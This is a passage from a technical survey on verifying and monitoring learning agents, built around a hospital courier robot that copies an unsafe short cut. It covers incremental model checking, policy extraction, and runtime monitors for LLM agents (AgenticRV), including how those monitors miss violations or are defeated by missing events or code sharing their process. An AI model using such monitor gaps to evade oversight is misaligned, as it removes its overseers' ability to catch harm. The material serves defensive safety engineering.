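If every sequence in L(S) satisfies a property, so does every sequence in L(S′). The argument doesn't depend on the property, so it covers everything the temporal logic can express. It even covers deleting a step between a trigger and its response, because the sequences that used this step disappear too.

That last point is less reassuring for a real robot. Suppose the courier loses its rule for handing over items. It will stand in the ward with the item, but Gordon's definition counts only infinite sequences, so a run that stops there is excluded from the comparison. A more realistic model lets the courier wait in place instead of delivering. That is a redirected action, and the table doesn't guarantee that it preserves a response property.

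Gordon's counterexample shows what can go wrong. The property is that every action *a* eventually leads to an action *d*. In state 2, the agent can do *e* and stay there, or do *a* and move to state 3, after which *d* always follows sooner or later. The agent then learns to stay in state 2 when it does *a*. Its plan now allows the sequence

b, a, a, a, a, …

in which *d* never happens. The same change can't break an invariance property, because the agent could already do *a* in state 2. Gordon proves this in general: a type of change is safe for all invariance properties exactly when it never makes a new state or action reachable.

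### When several agents learn separately

If each agent has its own plan and changes it independently, the only changes still guaranteed in advance to be safe are deleting transitions and allowing them for fewer actions. Redirecting an action is no longer guaranteed to preserve even invariance properties.

The lander shows why. Suppose it learns to stay in its transmitting state when it would previously have moved to its receiving state. In its own plan, this makes nothing new reachable. But consider what happens when all three agents act together:

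| Step | Far rover | Relay rover | Lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| State before | collecting | receiving | transmitting |
| Action | deliver | receive | transmit |
| State after | delivering | delivering | transmitting |

The relay rover can now only deliver, and the lander may transmit again at the same moment, which would break the first requirement. Before the change, the lander would have been ready to receive.

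A second check therefore needs the plans of all the agents involved. In Gordon's design, the agents take turns learning and send their plans to the agent with the most computing power, which combines and checks them. This suits a team with one owner. In an open system, a robot from another manufacturer may refuse to share its plan or change it without telling anyone. The checker would then have to allow for anything that robot might do.

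### What copying does to the guarantees

Copying another agent usually adds behaviour, and neither kind of addition in Gordon's table can be assumed safe without a check. The short cut is one kind, since it adds a transition from the corridor to the isolation room. The other kind allows an existing transition for more actions, as would happen if the courier copied a new reason for a move it could already make.

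Replacing a rule with a copied one is a little better, because it preserves invariance properties if the plan belongs to one agent and the copied rule leads somewhere the courier could already go from the same state. The short cut would fail the second condition even if it replaced the ordinary route, because P0 has no way into the isolation room.

The courier can safely copy restrictions from another robot. Suppose it learns not to leave the depot while an alarm is sounding, and adds this condition to its own rule. The condition only removes action sequences that its plan allowed, so every safety property that held before still holds. However, deliveries may suffer if the alarm never stops.

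### Searching only what has changed

For changes with no guarantee, Gordon developed incremental algorithms that use the fact that the old plan passed its check. They first save work when rebuilding the product automaton. With three 45-state plans and 12 possible joint actions, the automaton's table has 45³ × 12 = 1,093,500 entries. If one agent changes its response to one joint action in one state, they need to update only the 45² = 2,025 entries for that state and action.

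The search can also start at the change. It begins from the joint states that the first search reached and that include the changed state, and at first follows only the changed transition. For an invariance property, it can skip any state the first search visited, because the actions available there have already passed the check. For a response property, it has to revisit those states, because the agent may now reach one with a trigger still unanswered. In the worst case, the change makes most of the plan reachable and the search takes as long as a full check.

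One type of change needs no search at all. If a single plan merely allows an existing transition for one more action, it still leads to the same state, so only the new action can cause trouble. For an invariance property, the checker looks up whether that action is forbidden, and the answer is exact. For a response property, it applies a quick test with two conditions:

- The new action must not be a trigger.
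- If the transition previously guaranteed a response, the new action must be a response too.

The quick test never accepts a harmful change, but it rejects some harmless ones.

### Checking the courier's short cut

The short cut adds a transition, so the courier needs the search. The new rule applies when the courier is late and carrying an item in the corridor. The first check reached two such states, one with the courier disinfected and one without. From the second, the new transition leads directly to a violation. If the checker recorded how it reached each state, it can now return the complete counterexample:

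| Step | Event | Place | Disinfected | Carrying | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Shift starts | depot | yes | no | no |
| 1 | Courier loads an item | depot | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | Courier moves | corridor | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | Courier becomes late | corridor | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | Disinfection expires | corridor | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | Courier follows the learned rule | isolation room | no | yes | yes |

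Adding the condition `disinfected` to the learned rule isn't enough to fix it, because the disinfection can still expire while the courier is inside. The designers can reject the rule, or they can add a timer to the model, as they did when the shield had the same problem.

The short cut would probably have passed the acceptance test for learned rules after three punctual deliveries. The model checker finds the fault before the courier makes any trips, provided the rule stays switched off until the check is complete. An `active` condition like the one the artificial fish added to its rule would keep it off. Meanwhile the courier can keep using P0, so a check that takes all night does no harm. Speed matters more when the old plan no longer works, for instance because the lander's transmitter has broken.

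Stringer and colleagues propose a similar cycle for BDI agents whose actions stop working. The agent compares the result of each action with the expected one and marks actions that fail repeatedly as deprecated. A planner looks for a replacement among the existing actions, and the agent learns a new description of an action only if that doesn't work. AJPF can then check the patched plan. Stringer and colleagues recommend a controlled stop where learning from failure would be too dangerous, as with a drone in flight.

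### How much time the incremental checks saved

Gordon measured the algorithms on randomly generated plans for three agents. The generator removed forbidden actions and triggers, so that every plan satisfied its property before the change. These are the average times for 45-state plans, over 30 runs each:

| Change and property | Method | Full check | Incremental check | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
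| Any transition, separate plans, invariance | search from the change | 0.40 s | under 0.002 s | over 200 times |
| Any transition, separate plans, response | search from the change | 0.77 s | 0.09 s | 8 times |
| One more action allowed, shared plan, invariance | look-up | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s | about 100,000 times |
| One more action allowed, shared plan, response | search from the change | 2,871 s | 2,424 s | 1.2 times |
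| One more action allowed, shared plan, response | quick test | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s | nearly 500 million times |

The half-billion-fold speed-up applies only to the quick test and depends on an unusually slow full check, which kept listing violations after finding the first and averaged 12,553 per run. When the changes to separate plans broke nothing, a full check of response properties took 0.77 seconds, and the quick test would still be over 100,000 times faster.

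The quick test was also wrong on half of the changes to these plans and a third of the changes to 25-state plans, each time rejecting a harmless change. Gordon points out that an agent could test many possible changes in less time than one full check takes. This helps an agent that invents its own changes, but a courier that has received one particular rule has no alternatives to try. If the quick test rejects the rule, the courier needs a full check to find out whether the rejection was justified.

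The result for invariance properties is more useful to the hospital because the look-up is fast and exact. But it doesn't cover new transitions such as the short cut. Gordon's algorithms also handle only one change at a time, and the short cut arrives as two rules. They can't check properties with time limits, such as delivery within five minutes.

### Copying a policy so that it can be checked

Imitation can also make verification easier. A neural network may control a robot well but be too complex to check. If a decision tree can learn to imitate the network, a checker can examine the tree instead. A decision tree is a chain of yes/no questions that ends in an action, so it is easy to turn into logical rules.

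*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced a method for this called VIPER. It is based on DAgger, with the network as the teacher, but gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward. For the video game Pong, VIPER produced a perfect player with 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967.

In a simpler version of Pong, the network and a 31-node tree both scored perfectly in trials. But the checker found that the tree could lose if the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth and might miss it. Either adding a question to the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem. The researchers repeated the check after each repair and proved that the tree would never lose. Each check took less than five seconds.

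The original network didn't have this fault, but Bastani and colleagues note that they can't tell whether it has others. The proof applies to the copy, so the safest course is to let the copy control the robot.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, show how little a close copy can prove about the original. Their decision trees chose the same action as the neural networks of a team of drones 97.9% of the time. In the model built from the trees, the probability of a collision during a 200-step run was 0.3%. The worst-case limit for the networks adds the possible effect of a disagreement at every step:

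0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

A probability can't exceed 1, so this limit doesn't rule anything out. In simulations, the networks themselves collided in 0.2% of runs. That is good evidence that the result carries over, but it comes from testing rather than proof.

Farooq and Iqbal checked for collisions one pair of drones at a time, using a statistical model of the other drones' behaviour, to avoid searching all the drones' joint states. The checks took 18 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five and almost four hours for seven. The checking time grew much more slowly than it would with a full product automaton, though the statistical model adds another approximation.

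*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) uses ILP to extract rules from a trained agent's traces and so explain what the agent has learned. Its "activation rate" measures how well the rules match the agent's behaviour, and other measures show how far two sets of rules differ. Designers could use these measures to notice that a network has changed since they checked its copy. Rules that match well may still not cover every situation, just as the courier's notes on five trips left out disinfection.

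If a neural network controlled the second robot, extracted rules could still help the hospital. The shortcut would appear as a readable rule, and a checker could reject it before the courier used it. If the rules passed the check and the courier ran exactly those rules, the proof would cover the program in use.

### Repairing a policy with counterexamples

Gordon's cycle needs a method of repair, and *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) provides one for decision trees. Its verifier follows ranges of starting states through the tree and looks for any that lead to a violation. It then works backwards from the violation to earlier states in which the agent could still have acted differently. The agent trains from those states, and the verifier checks the new tree.

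König and colleagues first applied the verifier to six trees or tree-based policies that balance a pole on a moving cart. All had near-perfect scores, and three were made with VIPER's method. Bastani and colleagues had earlier proved such a tree safe for the first ten steps. All six passed for ten steps, but none could be verified for 200. Two had definite failures. For one of these, only 12 of 100 million random starting positions led to failure, so ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed the problem.

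Training on counterexamples raised the average number of steps verified as safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The same cycle without counterexamples reached 85.2. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs and did not verify any tree as safe for all 200 steps. As safety improved, the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500.

In a second task, a car has to reach the top of a hill. In 53 of 60 runs, the method produced a tree that provably succeeded from every permitted starting position, compared with 46 runs without counterexamples. The average score rose on this task.

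A repair of this kind would work for the courier only if the training rewarded it for staying out of the isolation room and the courier could tell whether it was disinfected. The proofs also require a known model of the environment, as the courier's own check does.

### Reusing old proofs

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) extends incremental checking to neural networks. Its verifier saves the dead ends it finds while answering one question and reuses them for the next. This helps when engineers ask many questions about one fixed network. Earlier tools, such as IVAN, reuse parts of a search after the network has changed, which is closer to the problem of checking an agent that learns.

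Another approach is to define in advance how far a network may change. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) does this by computing a region called a locally invariant domain, which resembles Gordon's list of safe changes. Making the region large enough to be useful is difficult. According to the paper, an earlier method's bounds were so loose that even a medium-sized network could learn only in vanishingly small steps.

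*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of letting a deployed language model learn is that it loses its certification, because benchmark reports and safety reviews all refer to one particular file. Its method lets the model keep learning without changing the released file, and a proof shows that training can't move the weights outside the permitted set. But if the model behaves differently after learning, the earlier safety review may no longer apply, even though the file is unchanged.

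Tracking what each proof depends on may be the most direct help for a logic-based agent. In *Learning to Formulate* (2026), AI agents design computing systems step by step, with a proof for every step. After a change, the system rechecks only the parts that changed and whatever depends on them. The paper proves that the remaining proofs stay valid if the record of dependencies is complete and no proof depends on itself, even indirectly. Because AI agents produce both the changes and the proofs, frequent rechecking is much more practical than when people had to do it by hand.

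The courier could keep such a record, but it would have to include what is absent from the program. The proof that P0 stays out of the isolation room depends on all seven rules and on there being no eighth rule that leads there. Adding the short cut changes none of the seven rules, so if the record listed only those, the system would wrongly keep the old proof.

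## Monitoring the agent while it runs

Checking the program again after every change still relies on a model of the hospital, and the model may be wrong. Runtime verification checks what the agent does, using a monitor, which is a program that reads the trace as it grows and compares it with stated properties. The result is the same whether a move came from P0 or from a rule the courier copied an hour ago. But a monitor covers only the current run, up to the present moment.

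Costantini builds monitors into the agent itself. Her toolkit has rules that allow or block a single action just before the agent takes it, and constraints that the agent checks at regular intervals.

### Allowing or blocking one action

A meta-rule is a rule about the agent's own rules and actions. Costantini writes meta-rules with two reserved words, `solve` and `solve_not`. Two of her examples, with simpler names, are:

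```
solve(do'(Step')) :-
    context(Now), role(Mine),
    permitted(Now, Mine, Step'), ethical(Now, Mine, Step').

solve_not(do'(Step')) :-
    context(Now), exception(Now, Step').
```

The primes mark names. `Step'` stands for the name of an action, which lets a rule refer to the action without performing it.

Before carrying out an action, the interpreter forms the action's name and looks for meta-rules that apply. If the action has a `solve` rule, the interpreter carries it out only if `solve` succeeds. If `solve_not` succeeds, the interpreter cancels the action and moves on. An action with no meta-rules proceeds as usual.

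The interpreter looks up the context and role at the moment of acting, so it can allow an action in one situation and forbid it in another. In Costantini's example, an agent may shoot an enemy in a video game, except when small children are watching. In real life, a citizen who meets a suspected criminal may shout or call the police, while a police officer may also make an arrest.

The courier could use this meta-rule:

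```
solve_not(move'(isolation_room')) :- not disinfected.
```

The meta-rule blocks the move whenever the courier can't prove that it is disinfected. This works for rules from any source, because the interpreter carries out every move. Unlike a shield, the meta-rule doesn't look ahead, so it would let the courier enter one minute before its disinfection expires.

Designers must supply the definition of `ethical` unless the agent learns it from labelled cases by ILP. A learned definition needs as much checking as any other learned rule.

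### Constraints over time

For properties that extend over time, Costantini uses A-ILTL, short for Agent-Oriented Interval Linear Temporal Logic. It adds time limits to the usual temporal operators. With s_j for the agent's state at stage j, the main ones are:

| Constraint | Holds if |
|---|---|
| ALWAYS(m, n) φ | φ holds in every state s_j with m ≤ j ≤ n |
| EVENTUALLY(m, n) φ | φ holds in at least one state s_j with m ≤ j ≤ n |
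| NEVER(m, n) φ | φ holds in no state s_j with m ≤ j ≤ n |

With a third number, k, the agent evaluates φ only in every k-th state. In practice, designers can write m, n and k as clock times and minutes. The interval operators can't contain one another, which keeps the logic no more complex than ordinary linear temporal logic.

A constraint can also include a reaction, written after the sign ÷, which the agent runs if it finds the constraint violated. In one of Costantini's examples, a building must stay between 19 and 21 degrees from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. The agent checks the temperature every ten minutes and, if it is outside the range, adjusts it with whichever energy source is cheapest at the time.

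The hospital's requirement, for a shift from 7:00 to 19:00, looks like this:

```
NEVER(7:00, 19:00; 10m)
    in_isolation_room, not disinfected
    ÷ leave_room_A, switch_off(short_cut), call_staff_A
```

The order of the reactions matters. If the courier switched off the short cut before leaving, it might have no rule for getting out of the room.

In *Self-checking Logical Agents*, Costantini calls such a reaction a repair. The paper also allows an improvement, which runs if the constraint holds. For example, a person who wants to lose five kilograms by 10 June goes on a stricter diet after failing (the repair) and returns to a normal one after succeeding (the improvement). Repairs can add or delete rules in the program itself, so a monitor could remove a learned rule without waiting for staff. But a repair can itself do harm, so designers should check the repairs along with P0 before deployment.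 This is feasible because the repairs are few and known in advance.

### Violations between checks

Suppose the courier spends two minutes in the isolation room while not disinfected, and the check runs every ten minutes. If the violation starts at a random moment, a check falls within it with probability 2/10 = 0.2. More generally, a check every k minutes catches a violation that lasts d minutes with probability

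min(1, d/k)

After ten such independent violations, there is still a 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% chance that the monitor has caught none of them. A check every two minutes would catch them all.

Violations may also not start at random times. If the timetable makes the courier late at five past every hour and the monitor checks every ten minutes starting on the hour, it might miss the same violation every day.

One remedy is to check a log instead of the present state. If the courier logs each time it enters or leaves the room and each change in its disinfection status, a check every ten minutes can find every violation in the log since the previous check, at most ten minutes after it happened.

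Costantini suggests checking more often or adding a safety margin. Suppose the courier's battery must never fall below 10% and can lose up to 2% a minute. With checks every ten minutes, the courier has to recharge if a check finds the battery below 30%, because it could lose 20% before the next one. A margin works for quantities that change gradually, but the courier can drive through a door at any moment between checks, so the meta-rule works better for doors.

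Costantini's cash machine uses both. A constraint requires the machine to contain more than a minimum amount for eight hours after each refill. If the money runs out between checks, the payout rule still compares the request with what is left and shows the customer an error message.

### Constraints that depend on events

Some properties matter only after a particular event, and other events can cancel them. Costantini writes these as evolutionary expressions. Costantini gives the example of a car that should work for six months after a checkup:

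```
checkup_P(Car):T : ALWAYS(T, T + 6 months) work_ok(Car)
    :::  long_trip(Car)*
    :::: accident(Car)
```

The suffix P marks a past event, here a checkup at time T, which triggers the constraint. The designer expects the events after `:::`, and they don't excuse a failure. The asterisk means any number of these events, including none. An event after `::::` cancels the requirement.

The two kinds of failure can have different remedies. If the car stops working without an accident, the expression is violated, and the owner could ask for a free repair under the guarantee. If there is an accident, the expression is broken, and the owner could turn to the insurance company.

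The courier could use an evolutionary expression to monitor an assumption. Its filter for the isolation room relied on each disinfection lasting a fixed time, say an hour:

```
disinfect_P:T : ALWAYS(T, T + 60m; 1m) disinfected
    :::  deliver_A*
    :::: spill
    | report_fault_A || request_disinfection_A
```

The action after `|` is the repair for a violated expression, and the action after `||` is for a broken expression. If the disinfection wears off after forty minutes without a spill, the courier reports a fault. Staff then know that the filter's model is wrong, even if the courier hasn't been near the isolation room.

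### Constraints that do the opposite

Costantini's own examples show how easily a specification can go wrong. One constraint should make the agent drop any goal that its designer didn't specify or its user didn't approve. The 2024 paper prints it like this:

```
ALWAYS
    goal(G), not designer_specified(G) OR not user_approved(G)
    ÷ drop(G)
```

By the paper's definition, the reaction runs when the condition is violated. The printed condition requires every goal to lack support from the designer, the user or both. A goal that both support violates it, so the agent drops that goal and keeps the unapproved ones. Changing ALWAYS to NEVER gives the intended behaviour.

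A constraint that should make a robot recharge every six hours seems to have the same mistake. As printed, it requires the last recharge to always be more than six hours ago. A freshly charged robot would try to recharge, and one that had run for seven hours would do nothing. The paper's constraints for temperature and for retrying unfinished goals are the right way round, so the mistake is probably not in the definition itself.

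The formal account of meta-rules has a similar problem. Writing ↑A for the name of action A, the 2024 paper has

A ← solve(↑A)

Taken literally, this means that permission for an action makes it happen. Costantini, Dyoub and Pitoni, in *Reflection and Introspection for Humanized Intelligent Agents*, have

¬A ← ¬solve(↑A)

so that an action without permission doesn't happen. This is closer to how the interpreter works. But the paper applies it to every action, which would also block actions that have no `solve` rule, and the interpreter is supposed to let those through.

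A human reader can work out the intention from the surrounding text, but an interpreter runs only the formula. An easy precaution is to test each constraint on two short traces, one that should trigger the reaction and one that shouldn't. Either trace would have shown that the rule about goals was inverted.

### Speed and cost

Costantini tested the approach on a DALI agent that manages a queue of customers' requests. The queue must never contain the same request twice, so that nobody can gain an advantage by asking repeatedly. The experiment compared a version using DALI's own features with one in plain Prolog by adding and removing up to 500 random numbers on a laptop. Plain Prolog was slightly faster with few requests, and DALI was faster with more. Costantini concludes that the new constructs add acceptable overhead and even improve efficiency.

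The experiment doesn't really support that conclusion. The printed DALI code checks for duplicates with an ordinary Prolog condition, not an A-ILTL constraint, and the experiment left out the frequency of checks. The Prolog version also rewrites its whole list whenever it adds a request, while the DALI version adds a single record, which may well explain the difference in speed. The experiment measured only speed and didn't test whether a constraint would catch a harmful learned rule.

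Costantini also estimates the cost of one round of checks. With f constraints, let m be the time to fetch a constraint from memory, a the time to decide whether it applies now, v the time to evaluate its condition, and b the time to decide whether it is violated or broken. The total is

O(f × m + f × (a + v + b))

which grows in proportion to the number of constraints. For example, 50 constraints at 2 milliseconds each take a tenth of a second. This uses 10% of the agent's time if it checks every second, but less than 0.02% if it checks every ten minutes. Costantini advises designers to keep constraints few and to match the frequency to how fast the environment changes.

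The estimate assumes that v has a maximum, but v depends on the rules the condition uses. If the courier learned the useless rule `disinfected :- disinfected`, an ordinary Prolog interpreter could keep applying it while trying to prove `disinfected`, and the check would never finish.

### Monitors outside the agent

A monitor can instead be a separate program that receives a stream of events. In *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*, Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026) describe a notation for such monitors that they have developed over about fifteen years. A trace expression defines which sequences of events, or traces, are permitted. After each permitted event, the monitor replaces its expression with one that defines what may happen next. If the expression doesn't permit an event, the monitor reports a violation.

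For the courier, assume that staff disinfect it only outside the isolation room, and only after the previous disinfection has expired. Let `other` cover events such as loading an item. The hospital's requirement is then:

```
Dirty  = (disinfect : Clean) ∨ (other : Dirty)
Clean  = (expire : Dirty) ∨ (enter : Inside) ∨ (other : Clean)
Inside = (leave : Clean) ∨ (other : Inside)
```

The sign ∨ separates alternatives, and the name after each colon is the expression that applies next. `Dirty` has no alternative for `enter`, so entering without being disinfected is a violation. It is also a violation if `expire` occurs while the courier is inside. These three lines stay the same no matter how many rules the courier learns.

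Trace expressions can also interleave several protocols and match each event of one kind with a later event of another. A finite automaton can do this matching only if the number of events is limited. According to Costantini, the time needed to check a trace in experiments usually grew in proportion to its length.

The monitor may miss an event, for instance because a message gets lost. The 2026 version assigns probabilities to the events it could have missed. In the main example, mission control sends a Mars rover a message every 30 minutes. While the rover is acting on its own, the message is a routine ping with probability 0.9, an order to go at maximum speed with probability 0.05, an order to stop with probability 0.03, and an order to slow down with probability 0.02. If no message arrives, the monitor keeps all four possibilities open until later messages rule some out.

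Each further gap multiplies the possible explanations. With four options per gap, five gaps in a row have 4⁵ = 1,024 explanations. Ancona and colleagues suggest dividing the work among several monitors that each observe part of the system. They have proof-of-concept code but have yet to run experiments in real settings.

A gap can also hide a violation. Suppose the courier is clean, and its next event is `other` with probability 0.8, `expire` with probability 0.1 and `enter` with probability 0.1. The monitor misses this event and then observes the courier entering the isolation room. If the missed event was `expire`, the courier has just broken the requirement. But the expression doesn't permit `enter` after `expire`, so the monitor discards that explanation. It keeps the harmless one, `other`, at probability 0.8 and reports no violation. Ancona and colleagues point out that this probability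 doesn't rise to 1, because the observed event may itself have been a violation. For a strict requirement, the hospital should have the monitor raise an alarm whenever any explanation of a gap would make the next event a violation.

### Monitors for language-model agents

An agent that runs on a language model has no complete list of rules to inspect, so developers rely more on watching what it does. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, a system that connects different kinds of monitor to one agent. The paper also describes an earlier system, AgentSpec, in which each rule combines a trigger, a condition and an enforcement action, much like Costantini's constraints with reactions.

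The test case for AgenticRV is an agent that responds to computer incidents. It collects diagnostics, saves a checkpoint, applies a fix and sends a report. One monitor allows a fix only if there was an approval within the last six steps and a checkpoint within the last three. It also blocks any report that another program has labelled as secret. A second monitor reads the text and destination of each report. Across seven scripted sequences of actions, the agent made 34 requests:

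| Active monitors | Unsafe requests carried out (of 6) | Safe requests blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| History of approvals and checkpoints | 2 | 0 |
| Text and destination of reports | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The first monitor missed a report to an unapproved address and a secret report with the wrong label. The second missed a fix without approval and a fix whose approval was too old. The monitors complement each other, but these results don't measure how often they would catch a real agent, because the requests came from a script designed to include these cases.

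A second test gave the first monitor too little information. An approval for one incident must not count for another, but when Ferrando removed the incident labels from the monitor's input, one unsafe report out of six got through. When the monitor received only the reporting events and not the approvals, it blocked both safe reports.

Ferrando states that if two histories look the same to a monitor but require different answers, no monitor that receives the same information can be right about both. For example, a monitor that receives only the courier's location can't distinguish a permitted visit to the isolation room from a forbidden one. Leaving out events can also change the meaning of a limit. If the monitor applies a six-step limit but no longer receives the diagnostic steps, an old approval will look recent.

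Many requirements exist only in ordinary language. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model trained to judge an agent's output against a long list of questions, such as whether a reply cites the regulation it applies. The answer to each is "yes", "no" or "not applicable". The model checked 1,000 questions against a text of about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) in 1.81 seconds. A hospital could use a similar model to check requirements such as "don't alarm the patients", at least for what the courier says to them.

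These verdicts are less reliable than evaluating a formula. In a human audit of the training data, the labels agreed with the majority of the judges on 88.4% of the items that could be scored. Even if each question had only a 1% chance of a false alarm, a check with 1,000 questions would produce ten false alarms on average. "Not applicable" also covers cases where the trace leaves the answer unclear, so someone may need to review those. Pitis and colleagues exclude rules that nobody could judge from the trace, and how well the monitor covers the rest depends on how well the questions express them.

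### Inside or outside the agent

The main advantage of a monitor inside the agent is access to the agent's goals and plans. Costantini's constraint on unapproved goals, once corrected, could stop the courier before it acted on such a goal. An outside monitor that receives only actions could not respond until the courier had taken its first step. The inside monitor can also repair the program, since it has access to which learned rules are active.

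But the program being monitored also determines what the monitor's conditions mean. The learned rule `disinfected :- late`, which threatened the protected rule about entry, would defeat the meta-rule and the NEVER constraint in the same way. The courier therefore has to reject learned rules that change any relation its monitors use.

An outside monitor with its own sensor wouldn't have this problem, and it would keep working if the courier's interpreter got stuck. But it has to actually run separately from the agent. Ferrando notes that AgenticRV limits the information each monitor receives but doesn't protect against malicious code running in the same process. An outside monitor also needs a way to intervene, such as control of the motors or the door.

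The hospital could use both. An inside monitor would check the courier's goals and make repairs, while a simpler one at the isolation room's door would enforce the strict requirement. The courier could also report its goals to an outside monitor as events, but that monitor would then depend on the courier to report them correctly.

### Limits of monitoring and possible remedies

A monitor that only detects violations can come too late. By the time the courier's NEVER constraint triggers a reaction, the courier is already in the room. The remedy is to check before the action, as meta-rules do. Ferrando proves that this prevents every unsafe effect under four conditions:

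- Every effect has to pass through the check.
- Checks and effects happen one at a time.
- The check rejects every unsafe request.
- A rejection or a failure of the monitor always stops the action.

The courier doesn't meet the first condition. Its disinfection can expire while it is in the room, which breaks the requirement even though the courier has taken no action that a monitor could block. The check at the door therefore has to account for the time left before the disinfection expires. If a staff member pushes the courier into the room, a monitor can't prevent the violation, but it can shorten it by raising an alarm or having the courier leave.

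Suppose a monitor enforces the property "the courier never tries to enter while not disinfected". One blocked attempt makes this property false for the rest of the run, so a monitor that blocks everything after a violation would keep the courier out even after staff had disinfected it. Ferrando recommends checking whether the current request is safe given what has actually happened, and recording the failed attempt in a separate log.

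Liveness properties have a different problem, which is that some are not monitorable. A property is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation could settle whether it holds. "Every request eventually leads to a delivery" is not monitorable. No finite trace can refute a liveness property, and none can confirm this one, because a later request may go unanswered.

A time limit solves this. Costantini observes that most of her interval operators have a "crucial state", usually the end of the interval, at which the answer becomes final. The courier's requests could have a limit of 30 minutes:

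```
EVENTUALLY(T, T + 30m; 1m) delivered_P(R)
    :: request_P(R):T
    ÷ raise_again(R)
```

The part after `::` supplies the values of R, the request's number, and T, the time it arrived. If the courier records every request on arrival, the constraint would repair the fault in P0 that loses requests while the courier is in the ward. The requests need numbers because Costantini's constraints use only the latest record of each event. Without numbers, a second request would replace the first, and the monitor would lose its record of the request that the courier had dropped. The time limit must also be realistic, or the courier will deliver some items twice.

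No monitor can check events it doesn't observe. If the courier's sensor wrongly reports that the courier is disinfected, a monitor inside the courier will repeat the error. A second sensor helps if it fails independently of the first. If each then misses 5% of expired disinfections, both will miss the same one only 0.25% of the time. Two sensors of the same make may well fail together, so the real rate could be much closer to 5%.

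A monitor also can't check a property that nobody wrote down. Costantini cites the view that specifying what to monitor is the biggest obstacle to successful runtime verification. A partial remedy is to list what the agent may do instead of what it may not. A trace expression that permitted only the moves in P0 would report the short cut the first time the courier used it, even if nobody had thought about disinfection. It would also report every useful new route, which staff would then have to review. Costantini hopes that future tools will derive constraints from specifications and test results. Even a complete list of permitted moves wouldn't cover harm the courier does while making a permitted move, such as running into a patient in the corridor.

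## Combining the checks into one safety argument

Someone at the hospital has to approve or refuse the courier based on several pieces of evidence: a model-checking result, a filter, some monitors and a procedure for accepting new rules. These pieces depend on one another. For example, a proof relies on assumptions about the hospital, and a monitor can detect when one of them is false.

### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

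Ferrando and colleagues built their method around this connection. Designers write down their assumptions about the environment once, using three kinds of statement:

- `when`: the agent holds one belief only while it holds another, such as that the driver is accelerating only while it is safe
- `before`: one belief or action has to come before a certain belief
- `cause`: an action always produces a certain belief

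A compiler turns the list into a trace expression. From this, the software generates both the environment that AJPF uses for the proof and a monitor for the running agent, so nobody has to keep two versions of the assumptions in step. The proof then has the form

for every r in Runs(P0), if r ⊨ E then r ⊨ ψ

where E stands for the assumptions. The monitor compares the growing trace with E. Until it raises an alarm, the trace is the beginning of a run that the proof covers, so it can't contain a violation of a safety property. A liveness property, such as eventual delivery, has support only if the assumptions go on holding.

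AJPF could finish its search for the simulated Mars rover only under nine assumptions. Three were that the wheels, mast and arm each report ready before the rover completes any movement. Two were that neither the mast nor the arm is ever open and closed at once, and four were that the commands to open or close them always work. The researchers then made the mast fail to open, and the rover went on to turn its wheels. At that point the trace expression allowed only the belief that the mast was open, so the monitor raised an alarm. The monitor took an average of 0.68 milliseconds per event, didn't slow down over traces of about 500 events, and used hardly any extra memory.

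An alarm means that the proof no longer applies to this run. The violation may be harmless, as when a driver brakes and accelerates at the same time without crashing the car. Ferrando and colleagues leave separating dangerous violations from harmless ones to later work, and suggest bringing in a human or a failsafe system. But the alarm may also come too late. The driver of their simulated car broke an assumption by accelerating in unsafe conditions, so the alarm could only follow the dangerous act.

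A reviewer should also check whether such a monitor's assumptions have time limits and where its data comes from. The rover's alarm came only with its next action, so a rover that stood waiting for the mast would have produced no alarm. An assumption about an action's effect therefore needs a time limit, and so does a fairness assumption. The courier's proof about deliveries assumes that the courier eventually gets its turn to move. No finite trace can refute that, but a monitor can check that the courier gets a turn within ten seconds. The monitor receives the agent's beliefs, so it will pass a wrong sensor reading that fits the assumptions. Ferrando and colleagues also have yet to prove that the generated environment always matches the trace expression.

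### When the program changes instead

If the courier adopts the short cut, it no longer runs P0, so the proof about P0 no longer applies to it. The assumption monitor raises no alarm as the courier drives into the isolation room, because the staff, the doors and the disinfection all behave as the designers assumed.

The hospital therefore needs a separate alarm for changes to the program. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a digitally signed certificate tied to specific versions of the agent's code, its language model and the rulebook used for testing. The certificate becomes void if any of these changes, expires after a set time, and can't pass from one agent to another. The last condition matters for agents that exchange rules, because the courier can't rely on the second robot's certificate for the short cut, even if that certificate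 is valid.

For a logic-based agent, the signature could include a fingerprint of the rules, which is a short code that a program computes from their text and that changes if the text does. The courier's beliefs change every minute, so a fingerprint of everything in its memory would constantly void the certificate. But a Prolog program can keep the fact `disinfected` and the rule `disinfected :- late` in the same store, and a fingerprint that skipped the whole store would miss the rule, which is the dangerous one. The designers therefore have to separate facts that arrive from sensors from rules that derive new facts. They should also include the `active` switches in the fingerprint, because switching a rule on changes the courier's behaviour without changing the rule's text.

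### Agents that repair their own plans

A broken assumption can lead an agent to change its program. In *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues implemented their earlier repair cycle for actions that stop working. The agent learns the failing action's new result, and a planner patches every plan that uses the action. For instance, if the move from waypoint 0 to waypoint 1 now ends at waypoint 3, the agent adds a move from 3 to 1.

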